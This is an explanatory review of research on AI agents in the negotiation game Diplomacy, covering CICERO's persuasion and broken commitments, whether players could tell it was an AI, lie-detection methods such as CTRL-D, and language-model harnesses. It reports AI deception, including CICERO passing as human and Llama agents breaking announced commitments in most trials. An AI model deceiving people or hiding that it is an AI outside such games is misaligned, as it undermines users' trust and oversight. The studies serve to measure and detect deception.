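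If players knew exactly which opponent was CICERO, the league would instead measure how well CICERO negotiates with people who know what it is. Its score might well fall, because players could gang up on it or learn to exploit its habits, but it could also rise if players came to see it as a reliable ally. This may be the more important measurement for practical uses, since Bakhtin and colleagues point to rules that require bots to identify themselves in commercial and political settings.

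Researchers could measure the effect by identifying the AI in a random half of the games, but they would need many more games than the league had. With a standard deviation of 25 points, they would need about 100 games of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, and about 400 of each kind for a five-point difference.

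## Assessing persuasion, cooperation and humanlikeness

One way to tell whether CICERO wins through its messages or its moves is to change what it can say, keep its planner the same, and measure how much its results differ.

When Wongkamjan and colleagues varied the form of communication in games between copies of CICERO, the best form, which let through only messages about moves, gained players only about 0.2 supply centres over random messages. Playing France instead of Russia made a difference of 2.8 centres, 14 times as much.

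CICERO is hard to sway with words, though, so the same test against people would be more informative. The researchers planned five to ten such games, with CICERO limited to messages about moves. If scores vary as much as they seem to have in the league, that many games could detect only a very large effect.

### Games with informed players

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games for their main study, totaling more than 200 player-hours. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO took the other seats. The humans came from online Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours. They had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in the league, and knew from the start that they would face an AI.

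Before each round of talks, the players also entered the orders they planned to give. They marked the messages they sent and received as true or as lies, and guessed which of their opponents were programs. The games produced 27,665 messages. CICERO sent about 205 per seat and people about 107.

### How a message counts as persuasion

To compare words with moves, the researchers needed to know what each message proposed. They used abstract meaning representation (AMR), a structured notation for who does what in a sentence. Annotators first converted 8,878 utterances from older games into AMR by hand. About half contained nothing about moves, and only 598 gave complete information, because players leave out what they can both see on the map. A program trained on these examples then converted the new messages. It scored 66.6 out of 100 for overlap with the human annotations, up from 22.8 before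 the Diplomacy training, but it still made many mistakes.

In the paper's example, England tells Germany that it can steal St Petersburg from Russia if it is in Sweden next turn, and offers support. The message names no units, but England has a fleet in Norway and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, so the proposal is for the German fleet to enter Sweden with support from Norway. Before the talks, Germany was planning to send that fleet to the North Sea, so if its final order is the move to Sweden, England has persuaded it.

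More formally, let $a$ be the order that one player proposes to player $j$, $P_j$ the orders $j$ planned before the talks, and $F_j$ the orders $j$ finally gives. The proposal counts as successful persuasion if

$$a \in F_j \quad \text{and} \quad a \notin P_j.$$

A broken commitment is the simpler case, in which a player says it will give an order, or agrees to give one, and then doesn't. CICERO's logged intent takes the place of the plan that people entered by hand.

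| Germany's plan | Germany's answer | Germany's final order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Agrees | Sweden | England persuaded Germany |
| Sweden | Agrees | Sweden | No persuasion, since Germany was going anyway |
| North Sea | Refuses | North Sea | England failed to persuade Germany |
| North Sea | Agrees | Norway, attacking England | Germany broke a commitment |
| North Sea | Agrees | Denmark, to defend against France | Germany broke a commitment |

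In the last row, Germany broke its promise, but it may have meant what it said and changed its mind later. The researchers still treat this as a form of deception because England might have acted on the agreement.

The automatic counts were checked against expert judgments on about 4,800 messages. For persuasion, 81% of the cases the method flagged were correct, and it found 72% of the real ones. For broken commitments, only 51% of the flagged cases were correct, and it found 71% of the real ones.

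### CICERO and people side by side

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats. If all the players had been equally good, CICERO would have been expected to win about 14 games, and would have had about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. CICERO also finished with more centres, on average, than human players did in each of the seven countries. The gap was small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and very large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

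CICERO was probably stronger than these players, but the setting may have helped it. Each copy of CICERO predicts the others using the same models it uses, and the copies didn't have to label messages while negotiating.

The results for communication look quite different:

| Measure | CICERO to people | People to people | People to CICERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
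| Messages flagged as broken commitments | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Messages the recipient marked as lies | 14.4% | 7.1% | Not applicable |
| Messages the sender marked as lies | Not applicable | 2.0% | 5.3% |

People and CICERO both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but people's success rate with other people was about twice CICERO's. CICERO partly made up for this by writing more. At these rates, it would have changed people's orders roughly 60 times over the 24 games, while other people would have changed them about 40 times, although there were also more copies of CICERO than people.

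CICERO broke commitments less often than people did. The count included many false alarms, so the exact rates aren't reliable, but the difference fits its developers' claim that it was mostly honest better than the view that it was an expert liar. Players nevertheless suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected other people. Their suspicions were unreliable, since only five of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies were actually lies. Some of CICERO's mistakes may have looked like lies, and people may also have trusted it less because they thought it was a program.

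The last row of the table divides the number of lies by the number of messages to each kind of recipient. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead divide by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% for lies to CICERO and 0.6% for lies to people. That exaggerates the gap, because people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO as to each other. They still lied to CICERO more often, which the researchers suggest may be because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge.

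The survey responses also suggest that CICERO was a less satisfactory partner. In 52% of the 42 responses, players disagreed that they could make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% when asked about other players in general. Only 17% of responses agreed that the AI players communicated transparently, compared with 45% for human players.

### What the persuasion measure misses

The measure works best for a single request about a single move. It uses only the previous message, so it misses many agreements reached through longer discussion. It also can't detect an agreement to form an alliance, because that doesn't name a move. If England spends three years making Germany feel safe and Germany therefore leaves its border undefended, England may gain more than from any single request, but the measure records no persuasion. It also doesn't count talking a player out of changing a plan, because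 the final order was already in the plan.

It can also count a move as persuasion when the message didn't cause it. Germany might switch to Sweden because France also suggested it, or because Germany took another look at the map.

Another problem with the comparison is that CICERO's low success rate may partly result from how it chooses suggestions. It picks from orders that it predicts the recipient is reasonably likely to give, and some of these will already be in the recipient's plan. Those suggestions can't count as successes, even if CICERO's message helped the two players coordinate. Similarly, people may have found CICERO hard to persuade because its plans were already good.

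Some evidence suggests that rapport matters in games between humans. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in messages from webDiplomacy. All eight correlated with gaining more centres in the same year. The correlations were weak, at 0.24 for discussing moves and 0.20 for building rapport. Each alone accounts for about 4 to 6% of the variation in gains. Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers with the same number of centres. But this doesn't show that rapport causes the gains, because a player whose alliances are going well has more reason to write friendly messages.

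### Could players tell that CICERO was an AI?

Bakhtin and colleagues found no message in the 40 league games that showed a player believed they were playing with an AI. One player said in a post-game chat that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but the other players didn't realize that it was. This is good evidence that CICERO could avoid attracting attention in fast games, but weaker evidence that nobody had doubts, since a player who suspected something had little reason to spend part of a five-minute turn saying so.

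Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players directly and concluded that people can reliably identify CICERO. They measured this with the F-score, which combines precision $P$ (how many of the opponents labelled as CICERO really were) with recall $R$ (how many of the real copies the player found):

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The average F-score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. However, roughly two-thirds of each player's opponents were CICERO, so a player who labelled all six as CICERO would have a precision of about 2/3 and a recall of 1, for an F-score of about 0.8. If the published scores treat CICERO as the positive class, they don't show that players could distinguish it from people. To show that, we would need to know how often players mistook a person for CICERO.

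Players who had faced CICERO before were better at identifying it than first-timers, who reached 0.77. They may have learned to recognise its writing, or just that it usually filled most of the seats. Players weren't very confident, with 29% of survey responses agreeing that the player could identify all the AIs and 33% disagreeing.

An informed player still probably has a better chance of spotting CICERO than one who isn't looking. An odd message that would pass for carelessness in the league becomes a clue. The player can also ask a direct question, such as why CICERO has just contradicted itself. Bakhtin and colleagues note that an agent has difficulty explaining its errors and may make more of them when it tries. CICERO would also have trouble with questions about life outside the game, because its filters block many of the words it might need to answer. Longer turns leave more time for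 follow-up questions.

An agent's moves might also reveal that it isn't human. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, describes how Diplodocus, Meta's no-press agent, often gave up areas that people would consider vital to defend and pushed into ones that would be easier to hold. An agent that plays better than people may therefore seem less human, even if its messages are perfect.

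Telling players about the AI also changes how they play. Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents* describes a laboratory experiment with a guessing game in which the best number to pick depends on what everyone else picks. People chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them picked zero, the best choice if everyone is perfectly rational.

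### CICERO as an adviser

If CICERO's strength lies mainly in its moves, its advice on moves should help people more than its advice on messages. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with PHOLUS, a version of CICERO that shows a player the moves and messages it would have chosen. The study covered 12 games with 41 people, totaling 117 hours of play. Some were experienced, while others had never played Diplomacy. CICERO also played and won eight of the games.

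On every turn, the researchers randomly gave each player no advice, advice on messages, advice on moves, or both. Players could ignore it, and they usually did:

| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 suggestions | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Experienced players | 6.4% of 2,807 suggestions | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These rates understate how useful the messages were, because players often reworded a suggestion instead of accepting it. For example, when PHOLUS proposed "bounce in Galicia again?", the player sent the same question as a full sentence.

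Gu and colleagues then estimated how each kind of advice was related to the centres a player gained or lost that turn, controlling for experience, country and the stage of the game. Players did best with both kinds of advice and slightly better than average with move advice alone. Having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centres per turn, which would add up to 0.7 over 14 turns. Message advice alone was also associated with losses.

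This fits the view that CICERO's moves are better than its messages, but the design may underestimate the value of the messages. The advice changed at random from turn to turn, so if a good message strengthened an alliance and helped the player two turns later, the analysis would attribute the benefit to whatever advice the player was getting by then.

PHOLUS's message advice could miss opportunities to negotiate. In one exchange, a player running Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. When Russia asked about the attack, PHOLUS suggested evasive replies, such as "I thought you were lying". The player instead asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, Turkey agreed, and Italy kept the centre. In the survey, players found the message advice useful for quick, simple exchanges but poor for specific plans, and said it often didn't suit their alliances.

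Novices seem to have benefited most. In five games where they received both kinds of advice, only one novice was eliminated, and in the other four games the novices finished with more centres than they started with. Usually three or four of the seven players in a game are eliminated. Gu and colleagues conclude that advice lets novices compete with experienced players. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because it comes from five games and there was no comparison group of novices who played entire games without advice.

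### Newer models

Much less is known about how newer language models negotiate with people in Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general models against one another and left human opponents to future work. Li and colleagues gave models situations from human games and compared the models' messages with those people wrote. The models used a different mix of tactics, and training them on human messages narrowed the difference. But this comparison tests style, so a model could do well on it without persuading anybody.

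*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. In its experiment, 216 people and several leading language models played the same trading games under identical conditions. Groups of people and groups of models made similar total gains, but the models traded more conservatively. Each group contained only people or only models, so these totals don't show which would do better if they negotiated with each other.

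## Detecting lies in Diplomacy conversations

In the 24 games with CICERO, people who marked another person's message as a lie were almost always wrong. Researchers have tried to build programs that detect lies more accurately. Some look for signs in the wording, while others estimate what the sender would gain if the recipient believed the message. Lies are hard to detect with any of these methods because most messages in Diplomacy are true.

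### Where the labels come from

Only the sender knows for certain whether a message is a lie, so the simplest way to label lies is to ask the sender. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the main collection of Diplomacy lies labelled this way, published as *diplomacy data*. The dataset contains 17,289 messages from 12 games between people. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed it. Each message is also recorded with the sender's number of supply centres and the difference from the recipient's. For example, Russia starts with four centres and Turkey with three, so an opening message from Russia to Turkey has a score of 4 and a difference of +1.

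About 5% of the messages are lies. *Should I Trust You?* counts 842 lies and sorts them by type. More than half fall under "other", and 286 are about moves. In one of these, Russia told Turkey that it would move from Ukraine to Galicia and asked for support. Much smaller groups cover feigned loyalty, false excuses and withheld information.

These labels differ from a record of broken promises, since a broken promise may be an honest change of plan and some lies aren't promises. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the example of a player who breaks a commitment and then claims to have typed the wrong order, which is a lie about a past event. They add that some top players deceive others without saying anything untrue. Senders would have no reason to mark those messages as lies, so a detector trained on the marks won't learn to find them.

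### How to read a detector's score

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, and that a detector flags 60 messages and is right about 15 of them. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged as a lie | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| True messages | 45 | 905 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The detector's precision is 15/60, or 25%, and its recall is 15/50, or 30%. The F1 score, which combines them, is about 0.27. Its accuracy is much higher, at 920 of the 1,000 messages, or 92%, but a program that calls every message true would be 95% accurate without finding any lies.

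Many papers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for lies and for true messages. The detector in the example has an F1 of 0.96 for true messages, so its macro F1 is about 0.62. The program that calls everything true gets 0.97 for true messages and 0 for lies, so its macro F1 is 0.49. A detector can therefore have a macro F1 near 0.5 without finding any lies, or above 0.6 when three out of four messages it flags as lies are true.

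*PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports a "new best" macro F1 of 0.60 on the Diplomacy collection. It doesn't give the F1 for lies, which is probably between 0.2 and 0.3. Two of the larger models in the paper's comparison had a macro F1 of 0.49 and 0.50, about what one would get by calling every message true.

PU-Lie combines a numerical summary of each message from the language model BERT with features such as hedging words, pronouns, sentiment and the difference in supply centres. It treats only the marked lies as certain and the remaining messages as a mix of truths and lies. This is slightly odd for this collection, since senders also marked their true messages, but it makes sense if players left some lies unmarked.

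### How well models and people do

Peskov and colleagues' best-known detector is an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in order and carries information forward. It uses the message, the preceding conversation and the balance of power. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared this detector with GPT-4 and with the players who received the messages, using 915 messages to or from the winner of one game.

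The language models received the state of the board, one season's conversation between two players and a short introduction to the rules, and had to identify which messages were lies. In the version that worked best, GPT-3 gave a first answer, and GPT-4 wrote feedback on it and then used that feedback to revise the answer. None of these steps used the correct labels.

| Detector | F1 for lies |
|---|---|
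| Random guessing | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, answering directly | about 0.22 |
| Players who received the messages | 0.25 |
| GPT-4, revising with GPT-4's feedback | about 0.30 |
| LSTM trained on labelled lies | 0.32 |

(The GPT-4 figures follow from the percentage differences that Banerjee and colleagues report.)

Surprisingly, feedback from GPT-4 also helped more than feedback from any of three expert Diplomacy players. However, at the usual rate of 5%, the 915 messages would contain only about 45 lies, all from conversations with one player. The reported error bars cover variation between repeated runs of the model, not between games. The scores in the top four rows above random guessing are close enough that their order could easily change.

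The comparison is also a little unfair to the recipients, who were trying to win and marked each message as a side task. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) describes people's tendency to presume that others are telling the truth. This habit is sensible in a game where 95% of messages are true, but it produces low recall of lies.

### Signs of a coming betrayal

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied relationships instead of single messages, to find out whether friendly conversation between two allies contains signs that one is about to attack the other. In one of their examples, Germany proposes a joint campaign, and Austria replies, "Sounds like a perfect plan!" and then invades Germany.

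The labels for friendship and betrayal came from the players' orders, so players didn't have to mark anything. Two players counted as friends if they had repeatedly supported each other over at least three seasons (spring or fall moves). A betrayal was a friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts, such as an invasion or support for the other player's enemy. Two allies moving into the same empty region didn't count as hostile, because allies sometimes arrange this so that both moves fail and the region stays empty.

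The data came from 249 online games with 145,000 messages. A friendship had a 35% chance of ending after two seasons and a 23% chance after ten or more, so Niculae and colleagues matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length, at a similar point in the game. They used only messages sent before the last friendly act.

On average, the future betrayer wrote more positively than the victim and said less about future plans. The betrayer was also slightly more polite, though that difference could be due to chance. A classifier using these and similar cues distinguished seasons in friendships that would end in betrayal from seasons in lasting ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% for chance.

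Niculae and colleagues say the classifier did better than the victims, who hadn't seen the betrayals coming. But this result follows from how they chose the cases. A player who expected an attack would probably have stopped helping or attacked first, so the data leaves out most of the betrayals that people foresaw.

They also tried to predict when a betrayal would come. Using only friendships that ended in betrayal, they trained a classifier to pick out the season just before the last friendly act, which made up 14% of the seasons. It reached an F1 of 0.31, compared with about 0.25 for flagging every season, so the cues helped only a little. As the betrayal approached, the betrayer became more positive but less polite, while the victim made more requests and talked more about plans. The victim's requests and talk of plans may also help cause the betrayal, if a demanding ally is more tempting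 to betray.

Wording is unlikely to reveal much more than this. As Niculae and colleagues note, players who could reliably spot a coming betrayal could avoid it. Players who knew the signs could also learn to stop producing them.

### Looking at incentives instead of wording

Liars have a harder time hiding what they stand to gain. *Should I Trust You?* introduces a detector called CTRL-D (Counterfactual RL against Deception), which looks for offers that are too good to be true. It first uses AMR, the structured notation from the persuasion study, to turn a message into proposed orders. It then uses CICERO's value function to estimate how well the sender and recipient would do if each followed the proposal or deviated from it.

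Suppose that Italy promises to attack Munich from Tyrolia and asks France to support the attack from Burgundy. France was planning to use its armies to defend Burgundy against Germany. Italy could instead break its promise and move to Piedmont, next to the French centre of Marseilles. The expected scores might look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

| France's orders | Italy attacks Munich as promised | Italy moves to Piedmont |
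|---|---|---|
| Defend Burgundy | France 0.16, Italy 0.15 | France 0.15, Italy 0.16 |
| Support the attack on Munich | France 0.20, Italy 0.18 | France 0.09, Italy 0.21 |

$F(x, y)$ is France's expected score and $I(x, y)$ is Italy's when France gives orders $x$ and Italy gives orders $y$. The proposed orders are $x^*$ and $y^*$, and possible alternatives are $x'$ and $y'$. CTRL-D computes three differences.

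Bait is what France expects to gain by going along with the proposal if Italy keeps its word:

$$\text{Bait} = F(x^*, y^*) - F(x', y^*) = 0.20 - 0.16 = 0.04.$$

Switch is what France loses if it goes along and Italy breaks its word:

$$\text{Switch} = F(x^*, y^*) - F(x^*, y') = 0.20 - 0.09 = 0.11.$$

Edge is what Italy gains from France's cooperation when Italy is following its other plan:

$$\text{Edge} = I(x^*, y') - I(x', y') = 0.21 - 0.16 = 0.05.$$

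All three values are positive, so the offer is attractive to France, dangerous if false and useful to a dishonest Italy. CTRL-D passes these values and BERT's summary of the message to a small neural network. The network learns from labelled lies which combinations are suspicious, so CTRL-D doesn't use a fixed cut-off for the values.

None of the three values directly compares what Italy gets by breaking its promise (0.21) with what it gets by keeping it (0.18). If the promised attack on Munich were worth 0.25 to Italy, Italy would have a good reason to be honest, but Bait, Switch and Edge would not change. Italy's preference can affect them only through the choice of $y'$, if CICERO's models suggest an alternative that Italy would actually prefer. The value function also can't fully account for what Italy would lose by becoming known as a liar.

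### Precision and recall of the incentive method

*Should I Trust You?* tests CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from Peskov and colleagues' collection, 80 of which were lies. It mainly compares CTRL-D with Llama 3.1 8B, a small general language model from Meta. For its direct judgement, Llama was given the board, the message and the orders that CICERO's models predicted for the sender. For its alignment judgement, it compared the promised orders with the predicted ones and flagged the message if at least half differed.

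| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 for lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% | 0.38 |
| CTRL-D with proposals written out by people | 96.0% | 30.0% | 0.46 |
| LSTM | 26.3% | 17.1% | 0.21 |
| Llama, direct judgement | 9.5% | 55.1% | 0.16 |
| Llama, alignment judgement | 14.7% | 6.5% | 0.09 |

CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Llama's direct judgement flagged 45.5% of all messages. It caught about 44 of the 80 lies, but flagging the same number of messages at random would have caught about 36. It often treated any difference between a promise and CICERO's prediction as a sign of lying, although an honest player may choose a different good move.

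Which detector is more useful depends on what happens after it flags a message. *Should I Trust You?* proposes warning players so that they stop and think before accepting an offer. Its stated aim was high recall, but CTRL-D had high precision and low recall. This may be better for warnings, since players would soon ignore a program that flagged almost half of their messages. They would still have to remember that a message without a warning may be false.

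Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could turn into orders. For example, it can't calculate anything from a false declaration of friendship. Its one false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its word.

The 95% precision is based on only 20 flagged messages, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as about 75%. The training and test messages came from the same 12 games, which may have made the test easier. CTRL-D learned from labelled lies, while Llama worked from instructions. The comparison doesn't include a version of CTRL-D without the three incentive values, so we can't tell how much of CTRL-D's lead comes from incentives and how much from training.

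A second test used games from Meta's much larger collection, which has no lie labels. Reviewers checked each flagged message by comparing the sender's promises with the orders they gave. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and 72.7% of those flags were correct, compared with 28.2% for Llama's alignment judgement. If 5% of these messages were also lies, CTRL-D would have found about a fifth of them, close to its recall in the first test. But the reviewers were checking for broken promises, so some of the flags counted as correct may be changes of plan rather than lies.

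### Do the results carry over to other games?

Velutharambath and Klinger combined 14 collections of deceptive and truthful English text, including fake reviews, court testimony and the Diplomacy messages. They trained models on one collection, tested them on the others, and found limited transfer between different kinds of text. The texts also vary greatly in length. Diplomacy messages average about 25 words or parts of words, while documents in a collection from the hidden-role game Mafia average almost 4,700.

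A lie detector trained on one game may not work on another, even a similar one. Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026), in *Looking Into The Past*, trained three conventional detectors on Mafia and tested them on 2,384 messages from human games of Avalon, in which players also have secret teams. Given one message at a time, all three detectors classified every message as true, which made them 82% accurate because about 18% of the messages were deceptive. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of true messages a detector classifies correctly, was about 50%, the same as guessing.

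The labels probably contributed to this. The Mafia data had no labels for individual messages, so Clay and colleagues counted everything a mafia member said as deceptive, including harmless remarks. In Avalon, players on the good side also have reasons to lie.

Clay and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model from Google. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 70% when they included the earlier conversation, which they present as evidence that context helps, but its balanced accuracy barely moved, from 52.0% to 52.5%. Context mostly made Gemini less likely to label messages as lies. The reported figures imply that it caught about 74% of the lies without the conversation but classified only about 30% of the true messages correctly. With the conversation, it caught about 26% of the lies and classified about 79% of the true messages correctly.

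General models can err just as far in the other direction, by missing lies. In one test in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), LLaMA3-70B received equal numbers of deceptive and truthful texts and identified only 2.5% of the deceptive ones. So how often a model not trained for lie detection labels text deceptive may depend more on the prompt and the kind of text than on whether anybody is lying. The strongest models of 2026 are well ahead of the models in these tests and might do considerably better.

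### Lies written by AI

A lie detector trained on people's wording may fail on lies written by language models, which write differently. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) reports that mafia members played by language models were harder to detect than human ones, and concludes that the models are better at deceiving in such games. Another possible explanation is that models' lies and true statements sound more alike than people's do. Detecting a player's role is also a different task from detecting which of its statements are false, and *WOLF* (2025) notes that earlier studies of hidden-role games hadn't systematically measured the detection of false statements.

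Incentive-based detection should depend less on who wrote the message. The second test of CTRL-D offers some support because its data included games with CICERO, but the reported precision doesn't separate CICERO's messages from people's.

A detector that looks for selfish reasons to break a promise may also miss lies that don't benefit the liar. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes a game in which agents announce whether they will order an expensive or a cheap meal before ordering. Llama-based agents went against their announcements in 98.4% of trials, usually by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. Because they all did this, they ended up better off than in the game's equilibrium, where everyone orders the expensive meal.

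One advantage of studying AI players is that researchers can ask them for a private plan before each announcement. In the conditions of *When Agents Lie* with the most broken commitments, the plans already described the intended deviation more than 90% of the time. The Diplomacy software in *Democratizing Diplomacy* asks each model after every round of talks to note privately which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them. These notes could label AI lies much as senders' marks label human ones. However, a note written after the talks doesn't show what the model planned when it sent an earlier message, and a model's account of its plan may not be accurate.

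Generated games are another source of labelled examples. *AVCORP* (2026) is a collection of Avalon games in which a language model wrote every line. But copying the correct deduction from the previous step solves 18 of its 25 test games, so a high score could come from keeping track of old conclusions instead of noticing new lies.

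## Getting general language models to play Diplomacy

A general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini, has no planner to choose its moves and no special training in Diplomacy. To play, it needs a harness, which is software that describes the game to the model, passes on its messages and turns its replies into legal orders.

In 2023, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had general models play Welfare Diplomacy, a variant in which players earn points each year for keeping fewer units than their centres allow. Everybody can therefore gain from disarming. The best models of the time did well when they played together, but an aggressive opponent could exploit them.

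In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Alexander Duffy, Samuel Paech and colleagues describe a harness they built for the ordinary game with negotiation. They wanted it to work with any model, including ones with 24 billion parameters, which can run on consumer hardware. A model of that size is about nine times as large as CICERO's language model but was small by the standards of 2025.

### How the harness works

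The harness turns the position into text. The model receives a list of every power's units and centres, the results of recent orders and the orders it may give its own units. It also receives its goals, its notes from earlier turns and a label for its relationship with each other power, on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

Models struggled to work out distances and threats from a plain list of positions, so the harness also describes each unit's surroundings. For an Italian army in Venice, it lists the neighbouring regions, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres that Italy doesn't own, with a route to each. The paper's printed example wrongly treats Tyrolia as a supply centre and gives a route from Tyrolia to Vienna through Bohemia, although Tyrolia borders Vienna. These mistakes may be limited to the illustration, but similar ones in a real game would mislead the model.

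A turn then has four steps:

1. All seven models write messages at the same time, to one player, several players or everybody. In the main experiments, they do this three times per turn.
2. Each model writes private notes on what the players agreed and what it plans to do, and updates its goals and relationship labels. It won't see the full negotiations when it chooses its orders, so it can lose track of anything it leaves out.
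3. Each model reasons in writing about its moves and then lists its orders in standard notation, such as "A Par-Pic" for an army moving from Paris to Picardy.
4. If a model takes more than 30 seconds, writes something the software can't read or gives an illegal order, the harness asks again. If that fails too, the unit holds. A model that fails during negotiations sends no message.

The notes partly serve the same purpose as CICERO's intents, because they record a plan. But unlike CICERO, a general model writes its messages before it chooses its orders, and its orders don't have to match its notes.

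The list of possible orders also leaves out support for other players' units. Models have to work out these orders from the map, so the orders that alliances depend on are among the hardest to write.

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models on planning puzzles, board games and Diplomacy, handles mistakes differently. Its general rule allows a model ten more attempts after an illegal move, and the model automatically loses the game if all ten fail. Under Duffy's rule, the same model might waste only one unit's turn.

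### Getting a small model to finish a game

In early trials, models often left their units in place and gave support orders that didn't work. Full games are expensive and their results vary a lot, so Duffy and colleagues looked for improvements by replaying a single turn 30 to 120 times with different instructions. This took about an eightieth as much text as playing the same number of full games.

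They used Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, to play all seven powers. Three changes increased the share of its orders that succeeded, and they worked best together:

- Repeating the possible orders in a short list, as well as giving them in the longer description of the board.
- Explaining support orders and adding 12 examples. Oddly, this did little for support orders and mainly improved ordinary moves.
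- Leaving out the record of earlier orders, which tended to influence what the model did next.

An order that succeeds isn't necessarily a good one, so the researchers also tried to make the models attack more. They tested three increasingly forceful sets of instructions on Mistral-Small, another model with 24 billion parameters:

| Instructions | Share of orders that were holds |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% |
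| Support your own attacks first, then those of allies | 45.8% |
| Holding usually wastes a turn, and even a failed attack forces enemies to defend | 40.8% |
| Holding never wins, with targets for captures and more examples of support | 24.1% |

Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France with the most forceful version, up from three of ten before. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The final version changed both the examples and the tone, so we can't tell which helped more. It might also do badly against players who attack an undefended border.

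### Results by model size

To compare models, the researchers had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small. The games ran until 1925 at the latest. Each model's score was

$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + C + W\,(Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}}).$$

$Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year the player was eliminated, or the final year if it survived, and $C is the number of centres it held then. $W$ is 1 if it won outright and 0 otherwise, and the last term rewards an early win. The published scores make sense only if the years count from 1900. A player that survives to 1925 with eight centres scores 25 + 8 = 33, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

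These are some of the 12 published results. The margins match 95% intervals.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Not published | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not published | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

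Larger models generally did better, though Llama scored higher than a Qwen model more than three times its size. The six best models were within about three points of each other, too close to rank reliably. Most of each score also comes from surviving. If Gemma survived every game, it averaged only about four centres at the end, one more than France has at the start.

The models' scores had a correlation of 0.65 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. With only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

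The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. Most models made more mistakes as they gained units, but o3 made hardly any more. Some of o3's advantage may therefore come from writing correct orders for a large army. CICERO did this automatically because its planner considered only legal moves. These models date from mid-2025, and the best models of late 2026 probably make far fewer such errors.

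The test also covers only one country, France, which had the largest advantage of the seven in the 2022 no-press tournament. All the opponents were copies of one small model that held too often. A high score shows that a model can exploit passive neighbours, but not that it could compete with six strong players.

### Whether talking helps

Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 40.6, almost the same as o3. The other players were friendlier towards o3, even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether this held o3 back by making it reluctant to take centres from its friends. When they reran the test without negotiation, o3's lead grew from 0.65 points to 3.1.

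This fits their explanation, but the evidence is weak. The reported significance levels imply standard errors of about 2.4 points for the lead with negotiation and 1.3 for the lead without it. The lead grew by about 2.5 points, but the standard error of that increase is about 2.8, so it could easily be due to chance.

Talking may have another drawback. Yao and colleagues report that interacting with many players could make o1, an earlier OpenAI model that otherwise planned well, reason less coherently.

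Negotiation may worsen a model's play because conversations add a great deal of text for it to read. Duffy and colleagues found that orders succeeded less often when the model had more text to read, though the text also grew with the number of units. Researchers could test this explanation by giving a model the same amount of irrelevant text in place of messages. If its play suffered just as much, the problem would be the length of the text rather than the negotiation.

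### A test of persuasion

To test persuasion, Duffy and colleagues set up a 1920 position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy. Turkey had one turn of negotiations to improve its relationships. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini each played Turkey, with Mistral-Small playing all the other powers.

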